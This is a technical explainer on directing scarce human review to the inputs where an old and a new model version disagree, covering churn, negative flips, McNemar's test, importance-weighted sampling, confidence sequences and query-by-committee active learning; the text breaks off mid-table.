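# Using disagreement between model versions to direct scarce human review

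## What changes when a model is updated, and what reviewers can check

A new version of an AI model usually handles some inputs better than the old version and others worse, so someone has to decide whether the update is worth making. Human reviewers can provide good evidence by reading and judging outputs, but a heavily used model produces far more outputs than they can read. One way to choose what they read is to run both versions on the same inputs and send reviewers the cases where the answers differ.

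The *incumbent* is the version now in use, and the *candidate* is the version proposed to replace it. A *label* is a human judgement of whether an output is right or acceptable.

### Why models change

Model updates can come quickly. Google released four versions of Gemini Flash (3.5 to 3.8) between May and September 2026. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) uses these versions to test whether newer ones do the same task better.

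Engineers retrain models partly to use new data as it accumulates. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, warn that a retrained model with very different predictions can harm the systems that depend on it. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) notes that retraining a neural network after a minor change, or even no change, alters its predictions, and that the differences may be largest on unusual examples. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) lists random starting weights, the random grouping of training examples, data preprocessing and hardware among the causes of such differences.

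Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, such as a company's own support conversations. It typically changes weights throughout the model, so its effects spread beyond the subject of those examples. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning in one domain is known to affect a language model's answers in others. A team that tests only the domain it meant to improve will miss those changes.

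Compression reduces the computing resources needed to run a model. Quantization, the most common example below, stores each of the model's weights with fewer bits. The compressed copy is supposed to behave like the original. Nearly unchanged average accuracy is weak evidence that it does, though teams often accept the copy on that basis.

A model can also change without its user doing anything. Many organisations rent a language model through an API, a connection over which their software sends requests to a supplier. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 such endpoints for more than four months, sending each the letter "x" every hour and recording the probabilities it returned for the next piece of text. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. The researchers could not tell a new model from new server software with this method, and the two suppliers that answered their questions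 declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

Some replacements are announced publicly but leave customers little choice. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) reported that from 14 September 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek would answer every request for its V4 Pro model with the smaller V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek described Flash as better on its own tests. Customers who had validated a task on Pro would still have to validate it again, and they would be switched to Flash without any change to their code. Providers also have a motive to substitute models quietly, because they can save money by answering a fraction of requests with a cheaper model while billing for the advertised one (*API-TAIL*, 2026). An audit of 17 unofficial resellers, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), documented undisclosed substitution, weaker capability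 and different safety behaviour.

An operator can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights by rewriting the system prompt, the instructions that precede each conversation. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on the platform X.

### Why labels are the bottleneck

Running a second model takes computing time, but labelling takes people's time, sometimes experts' time, and the number of labels needed grows quickly as the two versions get closer in quality. In *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*, Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021) simulated workers who repeatedly picked the better of two texts, one from each model, until the tally favoured one model with 99.9% confidence. This took 338 labels on average when one model's texts were fairly easy to recognise as better,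 and 4,491 when the gap was a quarter as large. Many updates are small changes to a model that already works, so comparing the old and new versions takes many labels.

A fixed set of labelled test examples is easy to reuse, but it may contain too few cases that the update affects. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a change that alters the output on 0.1% of inputs. A test set of 10,000 would then contain 10 affected examples, and the updated model would have to outperform the old model on at least 9 of them for the improvement to be statistically significant. If the same test set is used repeatedly, some candidate models can also score well by luck, and the set becomes less representative as real inputs change.

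Teams may instead release the candidate to some users and watch business figures. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) criticises this approach as slow, risky for those users, and no proof of correctness. Another option is to label a random sample of all traffic, which is statistically sound. But according to Balachandran, the two versions agree on 80% to 99.9% of traffic in realistic updates, so most of the labels go to cases that cannot show which version is better.

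Practitioners already had a workaround for this when Cormier and colleagues wrote their paper. They ran both classifiers on a very large unlabelled set (the paper's figure is a billion examples) and labelled only the "diffs", the examples on which the classifiers gave different answers.

### The review, step by step

Suppose a classifier marks incoming messages as abusive or acceptable, and its operator has a candidate ready.

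1. The operator runs both versions on the same 10,000 recent messages. The candidate works in the background, so users still get the incumbent's decisions.
2. A program compares the two outputs for each message. They match on 9,500 messages and differ on 500. The *disagreement rate*, written ρ, is therefore 5%. Nobody has labelled anything yet.
3. The operator selects the differences that reviewers will read. Here all 500 will do. If there were 50,000, the operator could draw a random sample; hand-picking the most striking cases would give a tally that does not represent the rest.
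4. Reviewers label the selected messages. With only two categories, one label settles both versions: if a message is abusive, whichever version marked it acceptable is wrong. The incumbent turns out to be right on 300 of the 500 and the candidate on 200.
5. The operator decides whether to release the candidate, hold it back or investigate further.

Reviewers never see the 9,500 messages on which the versions agree. Suppose, though, that someone could label those too, and found both versions right on 9,200 and wrong on 300. The whole picture would then be this:

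| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Incumbent right | 9,200 | 300 | 9,500 |
| Incumbent wrong | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 9,400 | 600 | 10,000 |

(The incumbent is right on 9,500 messages and the versions agree on 9,500, but these are different sets of messages. The equal numbers are a coincidence.)

The incumbent makes 500 errors (5%), and the candidate makes 600 (6%). The *risk difference*, Δ, is the candidate's average error minus the incumbent's. Here it is one percentage point, which is positive because the update increases the error rate. The 500 labels from step 4 give the same figure, (300 − 200) / 10,000, because the 300 messages that both versions get wrong add equally to each total and cancel.

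In step 5, Balachandran has the operator fix a tolerance in advance and seek one of two verdicts. One is that Δ is below the tolerance, which supports release. The other is that Δ is above zero, which makes the update a *regression*, meaning it is worse than the incumbent. This candidate fails if the tolerance is half a point. If the tolerance is two points, both verdicts are true, and the operator has to decide whether the update's benefits, perhaps a lower running cost, justify a small known loss.

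The first step assumes that the operator can still run the old model, but customers often can't once a supplier has replaced it. Inputs and outputs saved before the change partly make up for this, because the customer can send the same inputs to the current model and compare the outputs.

### Churn and negative flips

Cormier and colleagues introduced the term *churn* for the expected percentage of inputs on which two models' predictions differ. This is the same quantity as ρ, and they argued that much of it is waste. Suppose an incumbent model has 90% accuracy and a candidate has 91%. In the best case, the candidate keeps every correct answer and fixes errors on 1% of inputs. Churn is then 1%, every difference favours the candidate, and 10 labels are enough to establish the improvement. In the worst case, the candidate fixes all the incumbent's errors, which are 10% of inputs, but makes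 new errors on another 9%. Churn is then 19%, each difference has only a 10/19 probability of favouring the candidate, and reviewers must label almost 1,000 differences to be confident of the same one-point gain.

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the term *negative flip* for an input that the incumbent handled correctly and the candidate gets wrong. A *positive flip* is the reverse. The message example has 300 negative flips and 200 positive ones. Yan and colleagues imagine new photo software that mislabels pictures the old version had right. Each new mistake on an old photo feels like a step backward, even if total errors have fallen. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) argue in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* that negative flips also erode trust among people who work alongside a model and make the human-AI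 team less effective.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to the number of flips because it reflects only the difference between positive flips (wrong to right) and negative flips (right to wrong). Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would produce negative flips on 5.2% of images without changing the score. Even replacing AlexNet, an early image network, with the much more accurate ResNet-152 produced a negative flip rate of 3%.

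Compression gives a cleaner test, because nobody intends the compressed copy to behave differently. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models with their quantized copies on seven standard tasks. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the original model's, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or wrong to right. It seems odd that the two kinds of flip nearly cancel out, since there are several wrong answers to switch to and only one right one.

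One proposed explanation is that quantization slightly changes the model's probabilities, which mainly changes its answer when the top two options are nearly tied, and near-ties are more common among answers that were already wrong. In one 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the right answers on a multiple-choice test changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. A fair share of the changed wrong answers became correct. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in a model that answers questions about images, where 4-bit quantization changed 265 of 9,000 answers.

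With language models, some apparent changes between versions are just noise, because the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each of 2,000 exam questions ten times, and counted a change only when it exceeded what random variation would explain. The newer version gained 1.6 points overall, with 11.0% of questions reliably improving and 10.3% reliably worsening. When Cacioli compared single runs of each version, 329 questions appeared to change, but 83 of these showed no reliable change over the repeated runs, and the single runs missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes. So when a model's outputs are random, reviewers who rely on one run per version will spend some of their time on noise and miss some real changes.

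Published flip rates may not be directly comparable, because researchers divide by different totals. Yan and colleagues divide negative flips by all inputs, which gives 3% in the message example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by only the inputs that the incumbent got right, which gives 300/9,500, or about 3.2%.

The gap widens when the older model is often wrong. Yu and colleagues had language models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query and compared the grades with human ones. They report that moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0% of the older model's correct judgements under one prompt. But they also report that accuracy fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one dataset and from 60.3% to 38.7% on the other, so more than a third of the correct judgements must have become wrong. The 28.0% is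 consistent with those falls if it is a share of all judgements, in which case nearly half of the correct ones were lost. On the same reading, an upgrade of Gemini Flash Lite changed 5.7% of all judgements from right to wrong, even though it raised accuracy.

### Three questions for one review

An operator who asks people to review a model update may want to know any of three things, and people can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

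The balance of flips determines Δ, and therefore whether the candidate is worse than the incumbent. In the message example the candidate is worse, with 300 flips against it and 200 in its favor.

To find out what has changed, reviewers have to read the differences as well as count them. If the 500 differences had split 250 to 250, Δ would be zero, but the operator would still be treating 500 messages differently. Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 had improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, a pattern not visible in the overall gain. To look for causes, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash diagnose 4,933 negative flips within its own model series, and they checked 50 of the diagnoses by hand. The most common diagnosis, at 31.3%, was that the newer version had given too much weight to a single keyword or side topic. Engineers can use a finding like this to decide what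 to repair.

*Is the candidate good enough?* Answering this requires comparing the candidate with an outside standard, such as a limit on errors that the operator has promised customers. The answer can differ from the answer to the first question. A candidate may improve on a bad incumbent and still be unfit for use, or be slightly worse than an excellent one and still be acceptable.

Disagreement is directly relevant to only the first two questions. The candidate in the example makes errors on 6% of messages, so it would exceed an operator's limit of 5%. But reviewers who labelled all 500 differences would have found only 300 of those errors, or 3% of messages, which is within the limit.

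## The mathematics of labelling only the differences

In the message example, labelling only the 500 differences gave the same Δ as labelling all 10,000 messages would have. A little algebra shows why. We can also use it to calculate, before labelling any outputs, a limit on how bad an update can be.

### Why agreements cancel

Call the incumbent f and the candidate g. For an input X with right answer Y, a *loss* ℓ scores an output against the right answer. The simplest loss is 0 for a right output and 1 for a wrong one, but an operator could also make a missed threat cost ten times as much as a false alarm. B is the largest possible loss. For each input, let

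D = ℓ(g(X), Y) − ℓ(f(X), Y).

D is positive where the candidate does worse, and Δ is the average of D over all inputs. If the two versions give the same output, they incur the same loss, whatever the right answer is, and D is zero. So only the differences can contribute to Δ. They make up a share ρ of the inputs, and none of them can contribute more than B in either direction. Therefore

|Δ| ≤ Bρ.

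Balachandran calls the underlying fact the *support identity* (a quantity's "support" is the set on which it can be nonzero). In the message example, B is 1 and ρ is 5%, so the candidate can be at most five percentage points worse or better than the incumbent. If the versions had differed on only 0.1% of messages, the operator would have known without any labels that the candidate was at most 0.1 percentage points worse.

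The bound is often loose because flips in opposite directions cancel. In the example, the true Δ is one point, a fifth of the maximum the bound allows. When there are more than two possible answers, the versions can also give different wrong answers. Under right-or-wrong scoring, such an input counts towards ρ and uses up a label, but its D is zero.

The algebra is simple. Balachandran traces the practice of comparing models by their unlabelled disagreements to papers from 2004 and 2005, but statisticians were ignoring agreements long before then.

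### McNemar's test

McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, gave formulas for judging whether two percentages really differ when both come from the same people or matched pairs, such as the share of patients with a symptom before and after treatment. Two model versions that answer the same inputs also produce paired results.

Let b be the number of negative flips and c the number of positive flips. The test statistic is

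z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

If the two versions were equally accurate, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In 500 tosses, the number of heads is typically within about 11 of 250. The message example has 300 negative flips and 200 positive ones, so z = (300 − 200)/√500 ≈ 4.5. Chance alone would produce an imbalance that large roughly once in 100,000 trials.

The formula does not include the 9,500 agreements, so z would be the same if there had been 1,000 messages in total, or a million. The test can therefore show that one version is better, but the operator needs the total number of messages to work out by how much.

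The choice of formula matters when there are few flips. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe a study of 161 patients in which 16 changed in one direction and 6 in the other. The formula above gives a p-value (the probability of an imbalance at least this large by chance) of 0.033. An exact calculation from coin-toss probabilities gives 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. They found the exact test too cautious and recommend a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.035 here.

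McNemar's test takes both sets of results as given, so it saves no labels on its own. Reviewers can save labels by skipping the cases where the two models agree, because the test doesn't need them. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* (Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad, 2023) applied this to a neural network that screens heart recordings for an irregular rhythm. Experts labelled only the 307 of 4,302 recordings on which the old and new networks disagreed.

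They also wanted to know the new network's absolute accuracy, which differences alone cannot show, so they added the change measured on the differences to the old network's accuracy from an earlier study. This works only if the earlier figures still hold. They assumed that the old network correctly cleared 72.7% of recordings without the irregular rhythm. On a second, fully labelled set from other patients, it cleared 81.4%. The estimate for the new network, 87.5%, was still close to the 88.9% measured on the second set, but the implied improvement was 14.8 points on the first set and 7.5 on the second.

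### How much each label tells the operator

The *standard error* of an estimate is the typical size of its error due to sampling. For n randomly chosen inputs, the standard error of Δ is the standard deviation of D divided by √n.

In the message example, D is +1 on 3% of messages, −1 on 2% and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.05 − 0.01² = 0.0499, so its standard deviation is about 0.223. With 500 random labels, the standard error is 0.223/√500, or about 1.0 percentage point. This is as large as Δ, so the operator could easily conclude that the candidate is no worse. About 475 of the 500 labels would go to messages on which the two versions agree.

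Now suppose reviewers label 100 messages drawn at random from the differences. D is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, so its average is 0.2 and its standard deviation is about 0.98. The average over 100 labels has a standard error of about 0.098. Multiplying by ρ gives the standard error for all messages, which is 0.05 × 0.098, or about 0.49 percentage points.

| What reviewers label | Labels | Standard error of Δ (points) |
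|---|---:|---:|
| Random messages | 500 | 1.00 |
| Random differences | 100 | 0.49 |
| All the differences | 500 | 0.22 |
| All the messages | 10,000 | 0.22 |

The last two rows are equal because the extra 9,500 labels add nothing. Both rows still have some error because the 10,000 messages are a sample of the operator's traffic. Reviewers would need to label almost 2,100 randomly chosen messages to match the 100 labels in the second row.

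### Giving some differences a higher chance of review

An operator may want to label some differences at a higher rate than others. Suppose an automatic scorer flags 100 of the 500 as suspicious. Reviewers label all of those and a random quarter of the other 400, for 200 labels in all. The candidate is wrong on 80 of the 100 flagged messages and on 220 of the other 400.

On average, reviewers will find the candidate wrong on 80 + 55 = 135 of the 200 messages and right on 65. Without weighting, that tally gives a Δ of 1.75 points, which is too high because the flagged messages are over-represented. *Importance weighting* corrects for this by dividing each result by its chance of selection, so each flagged message counts once and each of the others counts four times. The weighted tally is 80 + 4 × 55 = 300 against the candidate and 20 + 4 × 45 = 200 in its favour, which gives the correct Δ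 of one point.

A message selected with probability 1/100 counts a hundred times, so a few such messages can dominate the result. *Active Comparison of Prediction Models* (Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, 2012) works out which selection probabilities give the most precise estimate for a fixed number of labels.

Let p(x) be the natural frequency of input x, and q(x) the frequency with which the operator samples it. Each sampled input gets the weight w = p(x)/q(x), and the estimate is the weighted average

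Δ̂ = Σ wD / Σ w.

This settles on the true Δ as labels accumulate, provided q is above zero for every input that can occur. A poor choice of q only makes it settle more slowly. With many labels, the variance of the estimate is proportional to

Σ p(x)² s(x)² / q(x),

where s(x)² is the expected value of (D − Δ)² for that input. The task is to make this sum as small as possible while the q values still add up to 1. At the best q, shifting a little probability from one input to another must make no difference. That requires p²s²/q² to be the same for every input, and so

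q(x) ∝ p(x) · s(x).

The operator should sample an input more often the further its D is likely to be from the average. For an agreement, D is exactly zero, so s is |Δ|. For a difference between two categories, D is +1 or −1 and s is close to 1. In the message example, each agreement should therefore be about a hundredth as likely to be selected as each difference. But there are 19 times as many agreements, so they would make up about 16% of the draws.

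Agreements need some chance of being sampled, even though they contribute nothing to Δ. The estimate divides by the sum of the weights, so it relies on the sample for how common agreements are. If agreements could not be sampled, the estimate would converge to 0.2, the average D among the differences, instead of 0.01. Reviewers don't need to label the sampled agreements, since their D is already known.

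An operator who has run both versions on the whole pool knows ρ, and can do better by sampling only differences and multiplying their average D by ρ. For 100 draws in the message example, this gives the standard error of 0.49 points calculated above, compared with 0.59 for the weighted average under its optimal distribution.

The formula can't be used directly because s(x) depends on right answers that nobody knows yet. In place of those answers, Sawade and colleagues use the average of the two models' probabilities. For two-category problems, they also consider a cruder option, assuming that each answer is right with probability one half. Both models then have the same expected error, so the assumed Δ is zero. Agreements get zero weight and all differences get equal weight, so the method samples the differences uniformly.

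When the true Δ is one point, the ideal weights for differences lie between 0.99 and 1.01, so treating them as equal loses almost nothing. The two approaches performed almost identically in the paper's experiments.

The full formula is more useful when outputs are numbers, such as predicted prices, because almost every pair then differs a little. For squared error, the best sampling rate is proportional to the squared gap between the two predictions when the models' uncertainty is very low, and to the gap itself when it is very high.

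### Checking the tally as it grows

The p-values so far are valid only if the operator fixes the number of labels in advance and looks at the result once. In practice people check a running tally and stop when it looks convincing, which makes a false conclusion more likely. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated an auditor who recomputed an ordinary 95% bound after every five inputs. The auditor wrongly certified 33% of updates whose rate of change was exactly at the limit, instead of the intended 5%.

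*Anytime-valid* methods avoid this problem, and a betting argument shows how. Suppose an operator wants to establish that ρ is below 2%. Starting with a stake of 1, the operator bets on each input that the versions will agree. An agreement multiplies the stake by 1/0.98, and a disagreement loses all of it. If ρ is exactly 2%, the bet is fair, and if ρ is higher, the bet loses money on average. Someone making fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20. If the stake reaches 20, which takes 149 agreements in a row, the operator can therefore conclude that ρ is below 2% with at most a 5% risk of error, no matter how often they checked the results along the way.

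Practical versions spread the stake over less extreme bets, so that one disagreement doesn't end the test. To extend the idea to a *confidence sequence*, we bet against every possible value of the unknown quantity at once and keep the values not yet ruled out. This gives a new interval after each input, and the probability that every interval in the sequence contains the true value is at least a chosen level, such as 95%.

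### DISCERN

Balachandran combines confidence sequences with the support identity in a protocol called DISCERN. The operator chooses a tolerance ε and a total risk of a false verdict, such as 5%, and divides that risk between two tiers.

The zero-label tier runs both versions on incoming inputs and keeps a confidence sequence for ρ. Once B times the upper limit for ρ falls below the tolerance ε, the inequality |Δ| ≤ Bρ guarantees that Δ is within tolerance, and the protocol certifies the update without any labels. This tier suits changes that should barely affect outputs, such as light compression. If Bρ is at most ε/2, the number of unlabelled inputs needed grows roughly in proportion to B/ε.

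This tier can pass an update but never fail one, since two versions can differ often and be equally good. In the message example, it could not certify the candidate at a tolerance of two points, because ρ is 5%. Usama and Qadir point out that it also doesn't help with updates that are meant to change answers. One of their updates taught a model a new filing rule for news articles and changed 23.7% of answers in an area that made up 8.9% of traffic. Those changes alone put ρ at 2.1% or more.

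They propose instead that developers declare, before training, where answers are supposed to change, and then bound disagreement everywhere else. This also needs no labels, but it shows only where the update changed answers, so reviewers still have to find out whether the changes are improvements.

The audited tier takes over when ρ is too high.

1. For each difference, software sets a probability π of sending it to a reviewer. The probability may vary from case to case but never falls below a fixed floor.
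2. The software draws at random with that probability. If the case is chosen, a reviewer labels it and the software records D/π. If not, it records zero.
3. Agreements also count as zero.
4. A confidence sequence tracks the average of all these entries, whose expected value is Δ.
5. The protocol certifies the update once the upper limit is below ε, and raises an alarm once the lower limit is above zero.

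With π fixed at 0.2 in the message example, reviewers would label about 1% of all inputs. On average, 0.6% of entries would be +5 and 0.4% would be −5, giving a mean of 0.01.

The probabilities can come from another AI model that predicts which differences look suspicious. A bad judge model wastes labels but does not invalidate the result, because dividing by π corrects for selecting some differences more often than others. The floor on π limits how large the weights can get.

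The operator can also run a separate confidence sequence for each language, region or document type, dividing the audited tier's allowed risk among them. A candidate could then be safe overall and still trigger an alarm for one language. The operator can divide the risk across a series of updates in the same way, but this controls only false verdicts, and small tolerated losses can still add up.

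### What a verdict costs in labels

To tell whether Δ is below ε, the operator needs a standard error of about ε or less. For right-or-wrong loss, where B is 1, n random labels give a standard error of about √(ρ/n), so the operator needs about ρ/ε² labels. With n labels on differences, the standard error is about ρ/√n, so the operator needs about ρ²/ε² labels. Random labelling therefore takes about 1/ρ times as many labels as labelling only the differences.

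For ρ = 5% and a tolerance of half a percentage point, this gives 2,000 random labels or 100 labels on differences. Both numbers must be multiplied by a factor that depends on the confidence required, and halving the tolerance quadruples them.

Balachandran proves that DISCERN achieves a label count of order ρ²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, even though the operator may stop at any time. The full bound has a second term of order ρ/ε, which allows for rare, heavily weighted results that have not yet appeared. This term matters in practice, since in trials at a tolerance of one point the number of labels needed grew in proportion to ρ, not ρ². The square law is therefore a better guide when the tolerance is much smaller than ρ.

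A matching *lower bound* shows that no procedure could, in general, need many fewer labels. Consider two situations with the same inputs and the same outputs from both versions. In the first, each difference is equally likely to favour either version, so Δ is zero. In the second, each difference goes against the candidate with probability (1 + ε/ρ)/2, so Δ equals ε. Only labels on the differences can distinguish the two situations. With ρ = 5% and ε half a point, this is like telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 55% of the time.

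The theorem applies when ρ is between 2ε and one half. For a 5% risk of error, the minimum in this case is about 53 labels on average, however the operator chooses them. The minimum is about 1,060 for someone who labels inputs without first running both versions on them. The twentyfold gap is 1/ρ again, but achieving this saving takes extra computing time because the operator has to run a second model on every input.

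### Selection must not depend on the answer

Importance weighting works only if the operator knows each difference's chance of being selected for review and that chance does not depend on the label, which nobody has seen yet. Reviewing whatever users complain about breaks this rule.

Suppose the message operator reviews only the differences that prompted a complaint. Users see the incumbent's decisions, so they complain mostly when the incumbent is wrong. Say they complain about 100 of the 200 differences it got wrong, and 30 of the 300 it got right. Reviewers would find the candidate right on 100 of these 130 messages, so it would look far better than the incumbent even though it is worse. No weighting can fix this, because the other 370 differences had no chance of review.

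The operator can still use complaints to choose cases if the remaining differences also have a known chance of being selected. Reviewers could label all 130 messages with complaints and a random fifth of the other 370, counting each of those five times. On average, the tally would be 30 + 5 × 54 = 300 against the candidate and 100 + 5 × 20 = 200 in its favour, which are the correct totals. Balachandran's safeguard is to fix the selection rule using only information available before labelling, and to draw the cases before anyone judges them. Reviewers must then label every case they are given, because skipping the hardest ones would bring the bias back.

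When an operator tests several candidates on the same inputs and releases the best, one may pass by luck, so Usama and Qadir divide the allowed risk among the candidates.

### Inputs must stay similar over time

DISCERN's basic guarantee assumes that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed population. If the mix of inputs shifts during the review, there is no single Δ to estimate, and the confidence sequence describes a weighted average over the period, which can hide a recent deterioration. Balachandran suggests restarting the sequence at regular intervals, which requires more labels. In simulations with sudden bursts of unusual inputs, restarting substantially reduced the error rate but left it slightly above the allowed 5%.

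A shift in the inputs after the review is a separate problem. Usama and Qadir give a limit for their own certificates that also applies to ρ. If no kind of input becomes more than w times as common, the rate of change cannot grow more than w-fold. An update certified with a ρ of 0.2% could therefore reach 0.6% if some inputs became three times as common. The limit does not cover kinds of input that were missing from the review.

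### Outputs must be comparable

The support identity also assumes that equal outputs have equal losses. This is true of category labels, extracted dates and multiple-choice answers, as long as the program that compares outputs follows the same rules as the reviewers who grade them.

The program that compares outputs should report a difference whenever it is unclear whether two answers match. Treating "5 May" and "May 5" as different wastes a reviewer's label on a case where D is zero, but treating two different answers as the same removes a case that may have contributed to Δ, and no later step will recover it.

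The identity still holds when outputs are random, but the randomness raises ρ. Usama and Qadir ran unchanged models twice, grouping the inputs into different batches each time, and 0.7% to 0.9% of multiple-choice answers changed. With that much noise, the zero-label tier could not certify even an identical copy at a tolerance of half a percentage point.

Some losses depend on more than the chosen answer. Two versions may both predict rain, one at 60% and the other at 90%, and an operator may care which probability is closer to the truth. Balachandran handles this by replacing the yes-or-no question of whether outputs differ with the size of the gap between scores, written η. The method needs a limit L on how fast the loss can change as the score changes. Then |D| ≤ Lη for every input, and

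|Δ| ≤ L × (average η).

For the squared error of a probability, L is 2. If the two versions' probabilities differ by 0.002 on average, their average losses can differ by at most 0.004, and again this bound requires no labels.

When the gap is too large for that, the saving in labels is less certain. Scores usually differ at least slightly on every input, so there are no agreements to skip. The number of labels proven to be enough depends on the average of η², and in the yes-or-no case that formula gives ρ/ε², the same order as random labelling. Sampling inputs with larger gaps more often, as Sawade and colleagues do, should recover part of the saving. Nobody has proved a matching lower bound for this case.

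The theory does not cover free text judged by people or by another model. Two versions of a chatbot rarely write identical replies, so under a strict comparison ρ is close to 1 and labelling only the differences saves almost no work. Measuring the distance between texts does not help either. Adding the word "not" can turn a good answer into a harmful one, so no useful limit L exists. A judge may also give the same text different scores on two occasions, so D can be nonzero even when the versions agree.

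The obvious remedy is to count replies with the same meaning as agreements, but then a person or a model has to decide which replies those are. Usama and Qadir had a language model make that decision, and it classified 11% to 21% of chat replies from an unchanged model as different in substance when only the batches changed. If the person or model making the decision wrongly calls two replies equivalent on 2% of inputs, the estimate of Δ can be off by up to 2% of the largest possible loss, however many of the reported differences people label.

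## Query by committee: choosing what to label by the split of votes

Since the early 1990s, researchers have used disagreement between models to choose what people label, mostly to train a model with fewer labels. This is a form of *active learning*, in which a program selects the examples it learns from instead of taking a random sample. The program trains several models, called a *committee*, and people label inputs on which the models give different answers.

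### The original algorithm

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky illustrated the idea with a guessing game in *Query by Committee* (1992). The learner tries to find a hidden number between 0 and 1 by naming numbers, and a teacher says whether the hidden number is higher or lower than each one. If the learner always names the midpoint of the remaining range, each answer halves it, so ten answers narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original width. Random guesses take about 2,000 answers on average to narrow it as far, because most guesses soon fall outside the remaining range and don't narrow it further.

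For a real model, the equivalent of the remaining range is the set of all weight settings that fit every label so far. Nobody can compute the midpoint of such a set for a complicated model, so Seung and colleagues used a committee to find one approximately:

1. Train an even number of models on the same labelled examples, drawing each at random from the settings that fit them all.
2. Go through unlabelled inputs until one splits the committee in half.
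3. Ask for its label, add it to the training set, and start again.

If a share F of the remaining settings output "yes" for an input, two models drawn at random from them will disagree on it with probability 2F(1 − F). This probability is about 2% when F is 1% and reaches its maximum of 50% when F is one half. So when two models disagree on an input, its label is likely to rule out a large share of the remaining settings.

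A learner can rule out settings quickly without reducing its errors quickly. If it has to find two hidden numbers, it could ask only about the first, halve the remaining possibilities each time, and learn nothing about the second. A committee avoids this because it selects from inputs as they naturally occur. Once its models have narrowed down the first number, they rarely disagree about it, so most of their disagreements concern the second.

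In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) proved that the error of a two-model committee falls exponentially with the number of labels if the information expected from each query stays above some fixed number of bits, g, throughout training. (The answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides one bit.) Reaching an error of ε then takes roughly (d/g) log(1/ε) labels, where d measures how flexible the models are. The learner still has to look through about 1/ε unlabelled inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. Under certain assumptions about the inputs, this information condition holds for perceptrons, which are simple classifiers with a flat boundary between two categories.

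The proof also assumes that the labels contain no mistakes, that some setting of the model labels every input correctly, and that the learner starts with the correct probability for each setting. Under these assumptions, the correct answers behave like those of one more randomly drawn committee member. So the chance that a member is wrong equals the chance that two members disagree, and the algorithm can safely stop after a long run of agreements.

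An operator comparing two versions of a model can't use this stopping rule. The incumbent and the candidate aren't drawn at random from a set of models that includes a correct one, so they can agree on thousands of inputs in a row and be wrong on many of them.

### From one split to a region of disagreement

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, asked for labels anywhere in the "region of uncertainty", the set of inputs on which at least two classifiers that fit the existing labels disagree. They approximated this region with two neural networks, training one to answer "yes" as rarely as the labels allowed and the other as often as possible. In a test of predicting whether an electrical grid would be safe from overload, the error was 4.21% with 500 random labels and 2,000 from the region, compared with 4.82% with 2,500 random labels. They warned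 that for a large network the region may cover almost all inputs until the network has nearly learned the task, by which time the method is of little use.

A single mistaken label can make this procedure discard the best classifier. The A² algorithm, which Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) introduced in *Agnostic Active Learning*, instead labels a random sample from the region and uses it to calculate a range for each classifier's error. It discards a classifier only when the bottom of its range is above the top of another's. The region then shrinks to the inputs on which the remaining classifiers disagree. A² can ignore all other inputs because these classifiers have equal losses there, which is the support identity applied to many models.

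A² never needs many more labels than random selection, and on some simple problems it needs exponentially fewer. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) describes how A²'s worst-case performance depends on the disagreement coefficient. Roughly, this measures how fast the region of disagreement grows as one admits classifiers that differ more from the best one. Noise limits the saving for every method. If the best classifier has an error rate of η, any method needs at least on the order of (η/ε)² labels to get within ε of that rate.

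### Scoring a split vote

With more than two models or more than two possible answers, some splits are more even than others, and *vote entropy* measures how evenly the votes are spread. If a share p of the models choose an answer, that answer contributes −p log₂ p, and the entropy is the sum over all the answers. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divide this sum by log₂ n, where n is the number of models, so that the score runs from 0 to 1.

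When four models split 2–2, the entropy of their votes is −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit, and dividing by log₂ 4 = 2 gives 0.5. For a 3–1 split, the entropy is −(¾ log₂ ¾ + ¼ log₂ ¼) ≈ 0.81 bits, and the same division gives 0.41.

| Votes of four models | Entropy (bits) | Score |
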